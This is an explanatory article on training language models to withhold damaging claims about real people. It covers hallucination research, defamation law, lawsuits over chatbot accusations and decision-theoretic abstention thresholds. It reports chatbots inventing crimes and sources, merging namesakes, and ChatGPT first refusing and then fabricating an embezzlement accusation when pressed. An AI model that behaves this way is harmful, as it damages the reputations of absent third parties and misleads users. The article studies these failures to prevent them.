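# Training Language Models to Abstain on Damaging Claims About Real People

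## What is abstention, and why treat claims about people differently?

In research on language models, abstention means that a model withholds a claim it could have made. The model may decline to answer, reply "I don't know", or leave the doubtful part out of a longer answer. Accusations are a difficult case because a model that wrongly accuses someone of a crime harms a person who took no part in the conversation.

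Suppose a prospective client asks a chatbot what crime Corwin Tashbrook, an invented accountant with no criminal record, was convicted of. The model can accuse him by making up a 2016 embezzlement conviction with two years' probation, deny that he has a record, hedge by writing that he may have faced fraud charges, or decline to answer. If it has the tools, it can also search court records and news reports. The denial happens to be true, but a model with no information about Tashbrook is guessing there too, and the same guess would mislead a client whose accountant really did steal. Searching is probably the best option, but the model still needs a response for when it finds nothing or finds a different Corwin Tashbrook.

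### How a model comes to invent a conviction

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each token from the ones before it. To write an answer, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, without consulting any record.

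Models are often accurate about famous people anyway. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives the example of Richard Nixon, whose misdeeds appear so often in the training data that a model can describe them accurately. For people who appear rarely, the model relies on whatever correlates with the words in the question. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that this association may have produced the accusation. The words "accountant" and "convicted" in a question could plausibly lead a model to mention embezzlement in the same way.

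Such an output is usually called a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. False training data can cause hallucinations, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining creates pressure toward them even when every training sentence is true. Their proof uses the model to classify a mixture of valid statements and random errors, labeling a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that sorts the mixture poorly can't reliably generate only valid statements, because its rate of false output is at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus some correction terms.

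Classifiers make errors on facts that follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, because those recur constantly in the data. A private person's criminal record looks much more like a birthday than a capital. However, the bound is only useful where wrong statements far outnumber right ones (each person has 364 wrong birthdays), so the comparison holds for an invented conviction with a charge, a court and a year, but not for a bare yes or no about whether someone has a record.

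Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters often favor confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how a grading model trained on their preferences learns to score such answers higher. Kalai and colleagues find a similar problem in the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests mark "I don't know" as wrong, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure.

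Developers can instead choose a score that gives a model some credit for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

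### Which forms of abstention keep the accusation back

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research, define abstention as the refusal to answer and then treat it as a spectrum. Their spectrum takes in expressions of uncertainty, answers that set out several perspectives without preferring one, and cautious answers with a disclaimer attached. Kalai and colleagues also mention omitting dubious details and asking for clarification. Applied to Tashbrook, the main forms come out like this:

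| Form | What the model might write | What the client takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | "I can't help with questions about this person's criminal history." | No accusation, though perhaps a suspicion that there is something to hide |
| "I don't know" | "I have no reliable information about any conviction." | No accusation |
| Omission of one claim | A paragraph on his firm and qualifications, with nothing about crime | Only the parts the model has support for |
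| Request for more detail | "Which Corwin Tashbrook do you mean, and where did you read about a conviction?" | No accusation so far |
| Hedge | "He may have a conviction for embezzlement, but I'm not certain." | The accusation, marked as doubtful |
| Attribution to a source | "According to a local newspaper, he stole from a client." | The accusation, with a newspaper behind it |

On a trivia question, hedging is a sensible compromise because the user gets a likely answer and a warning. It works much less well for a damaging claim, meaning a factual assertion about an identifiable person that would seriously harm their reputation if it were false. A client who reads that Tashbrook "may" be an embezzler will probably hire someone else. Wen and colleagues count it as partial abstention when a model declines to answer but then suggests what the answer might be. For Tashbrook, that is hardly better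 than a plain accusation. So for damaging claims, it is more useful to define abstention narrowly, counting only replies that withhold the claim.

Under American libel law, a hedged claim can likewise still be libel, as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* (2023). A writer who says they recall somebody's embezzlement conviction, but adds that the memory may be faulty, can still be liable. Labeling the charge a rumor, naming its source, or printing the accused person's reply doesn't remove the liability. A writer can be liable for repeating a charge even if they say it is probably untrue.

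The exceptions are narrow. The law protects accurate reports of allegations made in government proceedings, and it protects certain warnings to friends or relatives about rumors that concern them. Some courts also protect neutral reporting of serious charges that a prominent, responsible organization makes against a public figure. None of these exceptions protects a speaker who misreports the original allegation. This matters for chatbots because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, their false accusations tend to include invented quotations from reputable outlets. An invented source makes a falsehood more convincing, so attribution is useful only when the model has actually retrieved the source.

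A user who accepts a general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes may perhaps give up a right to complain, but Tashbrook accepted nothing, and Volokh notes that a user can't waive a third party's rights. Henderson and colleagues think a disclaimer would matter only if it led the user to understand that the output was untrue. Courts may require less. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, reasoning that the user knew ChatGPT might fabricate, so a reasonable reader in that position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. The firm calls those grounds narrow, and they seem to depend on an unusually wary user.

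Users may also become less wary as models improve. In *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk of Error*, Volokh quotes a warning from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". Users who find a model right on subjects they know will also trust it on unfamiliar ones.

### Lack of knowledge and refusal on policy grounds

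A chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" may lack the information, or it may have a rule against sharing it. Wen and colleagues separate these cases by scoring each exchange from 0 to 1 on three measures: whether anyone could answer the question as asked, the model's confidence in its response, and how well the question and response fit human values such as safety, privacy and fairness. A 0 on any measure means full abstention, and a 1 on all three means a full answer. For scores in between, the system's designer chooses a function to combine them, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds.

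The model should abstain from repeating Tashbrook's supposed conviction because it isn't confident that the claim is true. If it retrieves a court judgment against him, the case for silence about his record largely disappears. The model might withhold a private person's home address on grounds of values, even if it had the address exactly right, so better evidence of the address would not be a reason to disclose it.

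The aim is to train a model to withhold damaging claims about people unless they are very likely to be right. This is more selective than refusing every question about anybody's crimes, which a developer worried about false accusations could easily train a model to do. That model would also refuse questions about well-documented cases such as Nixon's. In the terms of Wen and colleagues' framework, whether the model answers still depends on its confidence score, and the possible harm to a third person determines how high that score has to be. Decision theory can give a formula for this threshold.

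### What counts as defamation

Defamation law offers one account of which claims about people do harm. In the United States, a defamation claim requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person. The speaker must have communicated it to someone other than that person, with some degree of fault, and it must have harmed the person's reputation. An insult isn't enough, and the details vary by state. The Digital Media Law Project's legal guide describes a defamatory statement as one that exposes a person to hatred or contempt, leads others to shun them, or injures them in their trade.

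Whether a chatbot's output is a statement of fact depends partly on the request. Henderson and colleagues discuss several prompts about a man they call Brian Lee. If a user asks for a story about a robbery by Brian Lee, the result is fiction and the user knows it. If the user asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed and the chatbot answers "robbery", that is probably a factual assertion. A request for facts to support the argument that Lee committed a particular robbery is harder to classify, since the user may want a made-up case or may already believe the charge. The question about Tashbrook plainly asks for facts.

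The statement also has to be about the person who complains. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, explains that where a statement could fit many people, the plaintiff must prove that it referred to them in particular. This could be hard to prove if a model merges two people with the same name. The statement must also reach someone other than the plaintiff, which lawyers call "publication". One reader is enough, so an answer in a private chat qualifies. If Tashbrook looks himself up and finds the false conviction, however, there has been no publication, because the tort protects a person's reputation and not their feelings.

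American defamation law has two main standards of fault. A private individual generally has to show negligence, meaning that the speaker knew or should have known that the statement was false. A public official or public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the standard has nothing to do with spite. The Supreme Court introduced it for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 and declined to revisit that decision on June 29, 2026, as Quinn (2026) reported in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*.

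Neither standard applies easily to a program, because a program has no state of mind. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to look at the company behind it. A private person could conceivably claim negligent design. They think actual malice is unlikely unless the company learns that its model keeps producing a particular false statement and does nothing.

Truth defeats a defamation claim, so an accurate report of a real conviction may ruin an accountant without being defamation, although the Digital Media Law Project warns that publishing highly private facts can bring other kinds of liability. Legal systems differ on who must prove whether a statement is true. Under the older common-law rule, courts presumed that a defamatory statement was false, and the speaker had to prove it true. *Sullivan* rejected that rule for American public officials, as the Media Law Resource Center (2023) recounts,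 and later decisions widened the exception. Courts elsewhere may also treat AI companies more strictly. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026) links to a report that a German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, because the court considered them Google's own words.

The fault element is the least useful part of this for training a model, because it determines who pays afterwards. A false claim that Tashbrook was convicted drives away the same clients whether or not anybody at the company was negligent.

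### The person outside the conversation

When a model hallucinates, the harm usually falls on the user. Someone who gets a wrong date for a battle can check it, ignore it or rely on it and suffer the consequences. The user can also check or ignore a damaging claim about a real person, but the harm falls on the subject, the person the claim is about, who usually doesn't know the conversation took place.

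A chatbot's false claim about a person can do harm even if its answer is only a first stab at research, because readers may have little reason to check it. Volokh makes this point in *The First Stab Theory* (2023), in response to perhaps the strongest argument against worrying about such claims. The argument is that people also report suspicions to the police as a first stab, and the law protects them because the police will investigate. Volokh's example is a search tool that routinely returns a fabricated quotation about malpractice by a Dr. Jane Schmane. A prospective patient can sensibly skip verifying it, since checking takes time and choosing another doctor is easy. If enough patients do this, Schmane loses her practice.

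Complaints to the authorities also come with protections for the accused. People can be punished for knowingly false complaints, officials can strike improper statements from the record, and the accused may get a hearing. Schmane has none of these protections against a chatbot's answer, and the model can repeat the quotation to many people, one query at a time.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a related point in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), when it refused to give publishers the protection of the actual-malice rule in suits by private individuals. The Court reasoned that private individuals are more vulnerable to injury because they have less effective opportunities for rebuttal than officials and public figures. Rebuttal is harder still when the claim appears in a stranger's chat, which the person can't read, than when it appears in a newspaper they can buy. Models also generally have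 the least training data about private individuals, so errors are most likely to be about the people least able to respond.

Ordinary post-training does little to correct this. The user or a paid rater judges the answer, and a fluent, specific, false account of Tashbrook embezzling money may please either of them. Tashbrook doesn't rate the answer, so the harm to him won't affect training unless the developer adds a penalty for it.

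## How have chatbots come to accuse real people falsely?

Most public information about chatbots' false accusations comes from lawsuits, lawyers' letters and complaints to regulators. The errors are of roughly four kinds. A model may invent an accusation, attach one person's record to another, describe a whistleblower as the culprit, or misstate a source it has retrieved. Abstention could in principle prevent all four, but the uncertainty the model would have to detect differs between them. It might be about whether a crime happened at all, for instance, or about which of two people with the same name a record belongs to.

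The cases can't show how often chatbots accuse people falsely. A case becomes known only if the subject hears about the output and has the means to pursue it, which is more likely for radio hosts, activists and companies than for private individuals. Several cases are also undecided, so often the only account of the output is the plaintiff's.

### Inventing an accusation

The best-documented invented accusation concerns Mark Walters, an American radio host. Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes what happened. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, was researching a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it had no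 internet connection and couldn't read the document. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. But Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Defamation in the AI Age*.

ChatGPT was right to abstain at first, but it gave way when asked again, even though neither the repeated request nor a link it couldn't open gave it any new information. One likely cause is that human raters prefer confident answers. Another is that repeated requests for a summary make a summary a more probable continuation of the conversation. When asked further questions, ChatGPT elaborated on the false claim, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. By then the accusation was part of the text that the model was continuing.

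Abstention therefore protects a person only if it lasts until the user supplies new evidence. If Riehl had pasted in the rest of the complaint, ChatGPT should have summarized it, but it should have refused a reworded request just as it refused the first one. A test that used each question only once would have recorded ChatGPT's first reply as a success and missed the accusation.

In March 2025 the privacy organization noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. According to the complaint, Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, and its reply mixed correct details, such as his home town, with a false claim that he had been convicted of killing two of his children. The model could have replied that it had no information about him. The correct details may have made the reply more convincing, but they were not evidence of a crime, so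 the model needed to assess the claim about a conviction separately.

The complaint relies on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway and requires personal data to be accurate. Unlike American defamation law, the regulation doesn't require a false statement to reach someone other than its subject, so it can cover an answer that only the subject saw. The complaint sets out allegations and is not a ruling.

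In a suit against Google, the American activist Robby Starbuck alleges that its AI products invented accusations on a larger scale. The judge, Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025 that attribute sexual offenses, a criminal record and other misconduct to Starbuck. He alleges that all 22 are false and that the products also invented sources. Google does not contend that the outputs are true. If Starbuck is right, a model that withheld accusations until it had found a genuine source would have produced none of them.

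One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This weaker safeguard might have failed in Starbuck's case. The allegedly false claim that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol appears in his list under four separate dates, and he had earlier sued Meta over a similar statement by its chatbot. The opinion doesn't give the prompts, which may have suggested the topic. Even so, a model can apparently repeat a false accusation quite consistently, and another company's model may repeat it too.

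### Mixing up two people

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in July 2023 over a summary by its search engine, Bing. The summary merged him with Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Quinn Emanuel explain that it described the educator's work accurately, then added the other man's criminal sentence after the word "however".

In a case like this, the model can correctly assign near certainty to the conviction being real while leaving doubt about whose it is. Suppose a model retrieves a judgment convicting a Corwin Tashbrook. It assigns a 99% probability to the judgment being genuine, but only 60% to the defendant being the accountant the client asked about. The probability that the accountant has this conviction is then 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%. The model will make the accusation if it uses only the 99% figure. Using the product instead will lead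 it to withhold the accusation, and it can usefully prompt the client to specify which Corwin Tashbrook they mean.

A German case from 2026 shows the same confusion in a newer product, Google's AI Mode, a part of the search engine that writes its own replies. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's report, describes an AI Mode answer about a doctor and former professor, which a colleague of his had come across. The search combined the doctor's name with the German word for a release from duties. The answer attributed to him another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act. A later search with additional terms brought up similar text.

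The regional court in Aachen remarked that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have found that the statements were false. If so, the system had access to the information needed to tell the two men apart, and a check before answering could have prevented the error. But the court did not report testing this. Chatbots often back down when a user objects, as ChatGPT did with Riehl, so a guilty man's denial might work just as well. A useful check would have to compare the two men's careers and dates, regardless of what anyone says about them.

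In a similar mix-up, Google's AI Overviews falsely associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other, disreputable companies. The judgment, LG München I (2026), also records that some searches combining a publisher's name with the word for "scam" later produced an overview that expressly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Such a warning is better than silence because it corrects a mistake that readers might make themselves. But the publishers say that another search, eight days after their lawyers' letter, still returned text much like the original.

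In both German cases, the user's search contained a word suggesting wrongdoing. Such a word may lead the system to look for misconduct and find a case involving someone else. A neutral question can apparently prompt a false accusation too. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that a search about his net worth produced a reply calling him a criminal.

Keene is suing Google in Illinois, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarizes his allegations. He alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murder, citing Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not say so. The television drama *Black Bird*, based on Keene's story, is about his attempt to win a confession from another prisoner, so the system may have attributed that man's sentence to Keene. According to Keene, Google apologized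 privately for an unknown error, yet another overview described him as sentenced to life in June 2026, more than a year after he first complained. If that is true, correcting one answer did not prevent the error in a later one, because the system writes a new answer for each search.

### Reversing a person's role

In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, said that ChatGPT had falsely described him as one of the people convicted and jailed over a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error, but he never sued, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes. As a result, no court has examined the output.

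ChatGPT identified the right man and the right scandal but gave him the wrong role. This may be the hardest kind of error for a model to detect. Accurate reports about a whistleblower repeatedly mention bribery, courts and prison, so a model that relies on which words occur together has plenty of support for linking Hood to the crime. More training data about the scandal could even strengthen the link. A model could presumably make the same mistake about victims, witnesses, prosecutors and crime reporters. Keene's case may be another example, since the other man was part of the same story.

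Abstention would have protected Hood only if the model's confidence had depended on who did what. Confidence based on general familiarity with the case would have made the model more likely to answer. A vaguer statement wouldn't have helped much either. "Hood was involved in a bribery scandal" is true, but many readers would take it to mean that he paid or received bribes. A model should state his role if it can do so correctly and otherwise leave out the scandal.

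### Misreading a source

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely described it as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The overview cited sources, but the company says none of them supported the claim. According to Quinn Emanuel, Wolf River says customers canceled contracts as a result and estimates its losses at $110 million to $210 million. The plaintiff is a company, but a system could make the same mistake about a person.

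According to Wolf River, this system had documents and went beyond them, whereas ChatGPT had none to read in Riehl's case. Having documents should make abstention easier, because the system can check whether any cited page reports that the attorney general sued the company, and drop the sentence if none does. An unsupported claim is also more dangerous with links beside it, since readers may take the links as a sign that somebody has already checked it. Techdirt quotes the Munich court's similar finding that the overviews about the publishers contained claims "that are not even made in the search results".

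Checking sources would not stop every error, though. The pages behind the Aachen answer may have correctly reported the other professor's conviction. A system that checked only whether a source contained the conviction would then have approved the accusation, so it must also check that the source is about the right person.

### What courts have decided

Only one of the American cases has ended in a reasoned judgment on whether the company was liable. Both German rulings are interim orders.

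| Dispute | Outcome so far | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Nothing between the parties, unless there is an appeal |
| Battle v. Microsoft, Maryland | Order to arbitrate, October 2024 | No public ruling on liability |
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | Settlement, August 2025 | The court never ruled on liability |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | Return from federal to state court, January 2026 | Liability and the cause of the losses |
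| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Refusal to dismiss, July 2026 | Who read the outputs, fault and damages |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | Refusal to dismiss part of the case, September 2026; amended complaint, October 2026 | Whether the allegations are true, and fault |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Interim injunction, May 2026 | Google's planned appeal |
| Doctor v. Google, Aachen | Interim order, September 2026 | Any full proceedings |

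By November 15, 2026, 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal by Walters, and no ruling on the substance of Wolf River's claim.

The Georgia court gave three independent reasons for its judgment in *Walters*. First, a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warning about the link, the warnings in OpenAI's terms and Riehl's discovery within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters had no evidence of negligence, let alone of the greater fault that a public figure must prove. Third, Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him.

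ChatGPT's initial refusals helped OpenAI in court, even though ChatGPT went on to make the accusation. A company can therefore benefit when its model refuses at first and then gives in under pressure, while the person accused gains nothing from the refusals. The accusation did Walters little damage because Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and distrusted the answer, but a client asking about Tashbrook would know much less.

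Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false statements. The court replied that this reasoning would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. It asked instead what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would do, and Walters had offered no evidence about that. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would judge it by. But that standard could change if most developers trained their models to withhold doubtful accusations, and a company that didn't might then find it harder to show reasonable care.

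*Walters* is a weak guide to other cases. Lambert calls its facts unlikely to recur and stresses that it is one trial court's view. He asks what would happen if many people received an output and believed it, or if the company had known about the problem. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media-law blog Inforrm, thinks a similar claim could also be hard to win in England and Wales, where claimants must show serious harm to their reputation, because one reader who doesn't believe the output is unlikely to cause such harm. But she doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more.

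Starbuck's case against Google raises several of Lambert's questions. On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss it. At that stage a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether the claim could conceivably succeed, so the ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams noted that the Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. She had no evidence about which disclaimers Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that readers believed the statement.

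Starbuck alleges that he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 outputs appeared. Adams did not know exactly what the letters contained, but she held that they might have identified the same false claims, in which case Google's failure to act might help prove that it knew. Walters had no comparable evidence.

Starbuck's evidence includes alleged admissions by Google's AI that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making false statements. Adams replied that the admissions might be true, which was enough for the time being. They are probably further inventions, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations and may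 well produce a confession if a user presses for one. The alleged admission of bias is itself a damaging claim about Google's engineers.

Disclaimers are in dispute in Keene's case too. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the warnings attached to them. In September, according to Bot Mutiny, Judge Thomas Durkin treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as an open factual question and let part of the case proceed. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. His amended complaint, filed on October 14, relies heavily on his repeated complaints to Google.

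On May 28, 2026, a Munich court concluded that because AI Overviews are Google's own words, Google couldn't rely on the legal protections for companies that merely host or list other people's pages. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the results for themselves. Techdirt reports that Google said the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate and announced an appeal. Even if most overviews are accurate, that does little to help a publisher whose own overview is wrong.

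The Aachen court applied the same reasoning to AI Mode on September 24. It added that Google had known about the error, since the doctor had complained twice. As Pfitzer explains, the doctor didn't need to prove that Google was at fault, because the rule he relied on obliges whoever causes such an infringement to stop it. This accounts for much of the difference from the American cases, where plaintiffs seek damages and tend to have trouble proving fault.

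The German orders cover only specific statements. The Aachen court prohibited three versions of the text about one doctor, after they had appeared and Google had refused to remove them. The Munich order covers listed claims about two companies. A system that composes a new answer for every search can make the same accusation in other words, or about somebody who never finds out. Google could block a claimant's name entirely, but that would also hide true information. To protect people who haven't complained, the model itself has to detect when it lacks enough information to accuse someone.

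## When is silence better than an answer?

A model is rarely certain of a claim about a person, so it needs a rule for how certain it must be to answer. The required certainty depends on the value of a right answer, a wrong answer and silence. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago in pattern recognition, for example with machines that could either name a printed character or reject it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for deciding when to reject.

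### Chow's rule

The rule minimizes expected loss, the average loss over many similar cases. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) explains, the system finds the candidate answer with the smallest expected loss and gives it only if that loss is no greater than the fixed loss for rejecting. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and 0.1 for rejecting. A candidate that has probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p is at most 0.1, which means when p is at least 0.9.

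Research on language models usually writes the problem as a score. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ is the error penalty. The expected score for making a claim is then:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0 whatever the truth turns out to be. Making the claim is at least as good as staying silent when:

p − λ(1 − p) ≥ 0

p(1 + λ) ≥ λ

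p ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side of the last line is the confidence threshold, t. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) arrive at the same threshold for their training rewards in *Honesty over Accuracy*. OpenAI reverses the formula for tests. The tester chooses t, tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. For example, a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points.

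At λ = 99, one false accusation cancels out 99 true ones. A model that is 98% sure of a claim should stay silent, because making the claim would score 0.98 − 99 × 0.02, or −1, on average. At this penalty, a source that is right 98% of the time does more harm than good, even though many people would consider it very reliable.

The confidence threshold for stating a claim depends on the claim, not on the model. A model might be 80% sure that Corwin Tashbrook, the invented accountant, studied in Leeds, and 98% sure that he has a conviction for embezzlement. If a mistake about his university loses 1 point, the threshold for that claim is 0.5 and the model should mention Leeds. It should leave out the conviction, even though it is surer of it, because the threshold for that claim is above 0.98. A single cutoff for all claims would get at least one of these wrong.

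### What silence costs

Scoring abstention at zero assumes that the client loses nothing when the model says it doesn't know. That seems wrong if Tashbrook really is an embezzler and the client goes on to hire him. Let C be the cost of abstaining, so that silence scores −C. The model should now make the claim when:

p − λ(1 − p) ≥ −C

p(1 + λ) ≥ λ − C

p ≥ (λ − C)/(1 + λ)

| Error penalty λ | Threshold when C = 0 | When C = 1 | When C = 10 |
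|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Always answer | Always answer |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Always answer |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Once the penalty for silence, C, reaches the penalty for an error, λ, the model should always answer. At λ = 99, raising C from 0 to 10 lowers the confidence threshold t from 0.99 to 0.89. This raises the chance of error that the model may accept, 1 − t = (1 + C)/(1 + λ), from 1% to 11%. A developer who penalizes unhelpfulness can therefore undo most of the protection that a large λ was meant to provide.

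Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, offer one way to interpret C. A user who gets an unnecessary refusal may turn to customer support or another system, which have limited capacity. Lei and colleagues prove that capping the total number of unnecessary refusals is equivalent to applying a fixed penalty to each one. Economists call this penalty a shadow price, and it equals the benefit of allowing one more refusal. If there is capacity to spare, the penalty is zero. Their main experiments set C at 2, which at λ = 99 would give a threshold of 0.97.

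This works well for a help desk, but it measures the burden on the service, not what happens to a client who hires a thief. The formula also adds together harms to different people, C to the user and λ to the subject of a false accusation. Raising C to make the model more useful exposes people like Tashbrook to more risk without benefiting them.

### A thousand damaging claims

A hypothetical model could make 1,000 damaging claims about different people. It has 99.5% confidence in 700 of them, 90% in 200 and 60% in the other 100, and those figures are accurate. The penalty for an error is 99, and silence has no penalty.

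| Model's confidence | Claims | Expected true | Expected false | Score if the model asserts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 700 | 696.5 | 3.5 | +350 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 | −1,800 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | −3,900 |
| All | 1,000 | 936.5 | 63.5 | −5,350 |

If the model asserts everything, it is right almost 94% of the time but scores −5,350, far worse than if it had asserted nothing. If it asserts only the claims above the 0.99 threshold, it scores +350, but it withholds 240 true claims to avoid 60 false ones. An ordinary accuracy test, which counts only right answers, would give the higher score to the model that asserts everything, 936.5 points to 696.5.

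With C = 10, a model that asserts only the 700 most certain claims loses 3,000 points for staying silent on the other 300, and its total score is now −2,650. If it also asserts the 200 claims that are 90% certain, its total rises to −2,450. The best policy now includes these 200 extra accusations, about 20 of which will be false.

A cap on refusals leads to a similar result. If the client's firm has staff to look into only 100 unanswered questions, the model has to assert the 90% claims and abstain on the 60% ones. Each 90% claim loses 9 points on average, so allowing one more refusal would be worth 9 points. The shadow price is therefore 9, and setting C = 9 in the formula gives a threshold of exactly 0.90.

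### Selective risk and coverage

Often nobody can say what λ should be. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask readers to imagine setting the costs for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Franc and colleagues mention cases where errors and rejections have costs in different units. This can happen with claims about real people, where an error can damage a stranger's reputation and an abstention can waste a client's afternoon.

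A developer can also describe a model's behavior without choosing a penalty, by using coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of questions or claims on which the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives. In the example, asserting only the 99.5% claims gives a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 0.5%. Adding the 90% claims raises coverage to 90% and selective risk to 2.6%, and asserting everything raises them to 100% and 6.35%.

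A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. If the model's confidence is informative, the curve starts low and rises as coverage expands to more doubtful claims. The curve is roughly flat if the confidence is uninformative, and abstaining more often then doesn't make the model more reliable, because it removes true and false claims in the same proportion.

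A developer can use these quantities to set a target, either by fixing the highest acceptable selective risk and seeking the most coverage, or by fixing the coverage and seeking the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both targets lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, in which the system ranks cases by expected loss and abstains on those above a cutoff. The strategies differ only in where the cutoff falls.

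That difference matters a great deal for accusations. A 1% limit on selective risk is looser than a 0.99 threshold, though a developer might think the two are equivalent. The 700 most certain claims have a selective risk of only 0.5%, so the model can add some worse ones before the average reaches 1%. The strategy with the most coverage adds about 39 of the 200 claims held with 90% confidence. Since those 200 are equally doubtful, it chooses at random, asserting each with a probability of about 19%. The model then accuses 739 people, about 7 of them innocent, and its score at λ = 99 falls from +350 to zero.

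Chow's rule requires every claim to clear the threshold, whereas a target for selective risk limits only the average error rate across the claims the model makes. If the model accuses someone at 90% confidence, the accuracy of its accusations against other people doesn't help that person. A threshold on each claim is therefore the better safeguard for damaging claims, and selective risk is more useful for checking afterwards how well the threshold worked.

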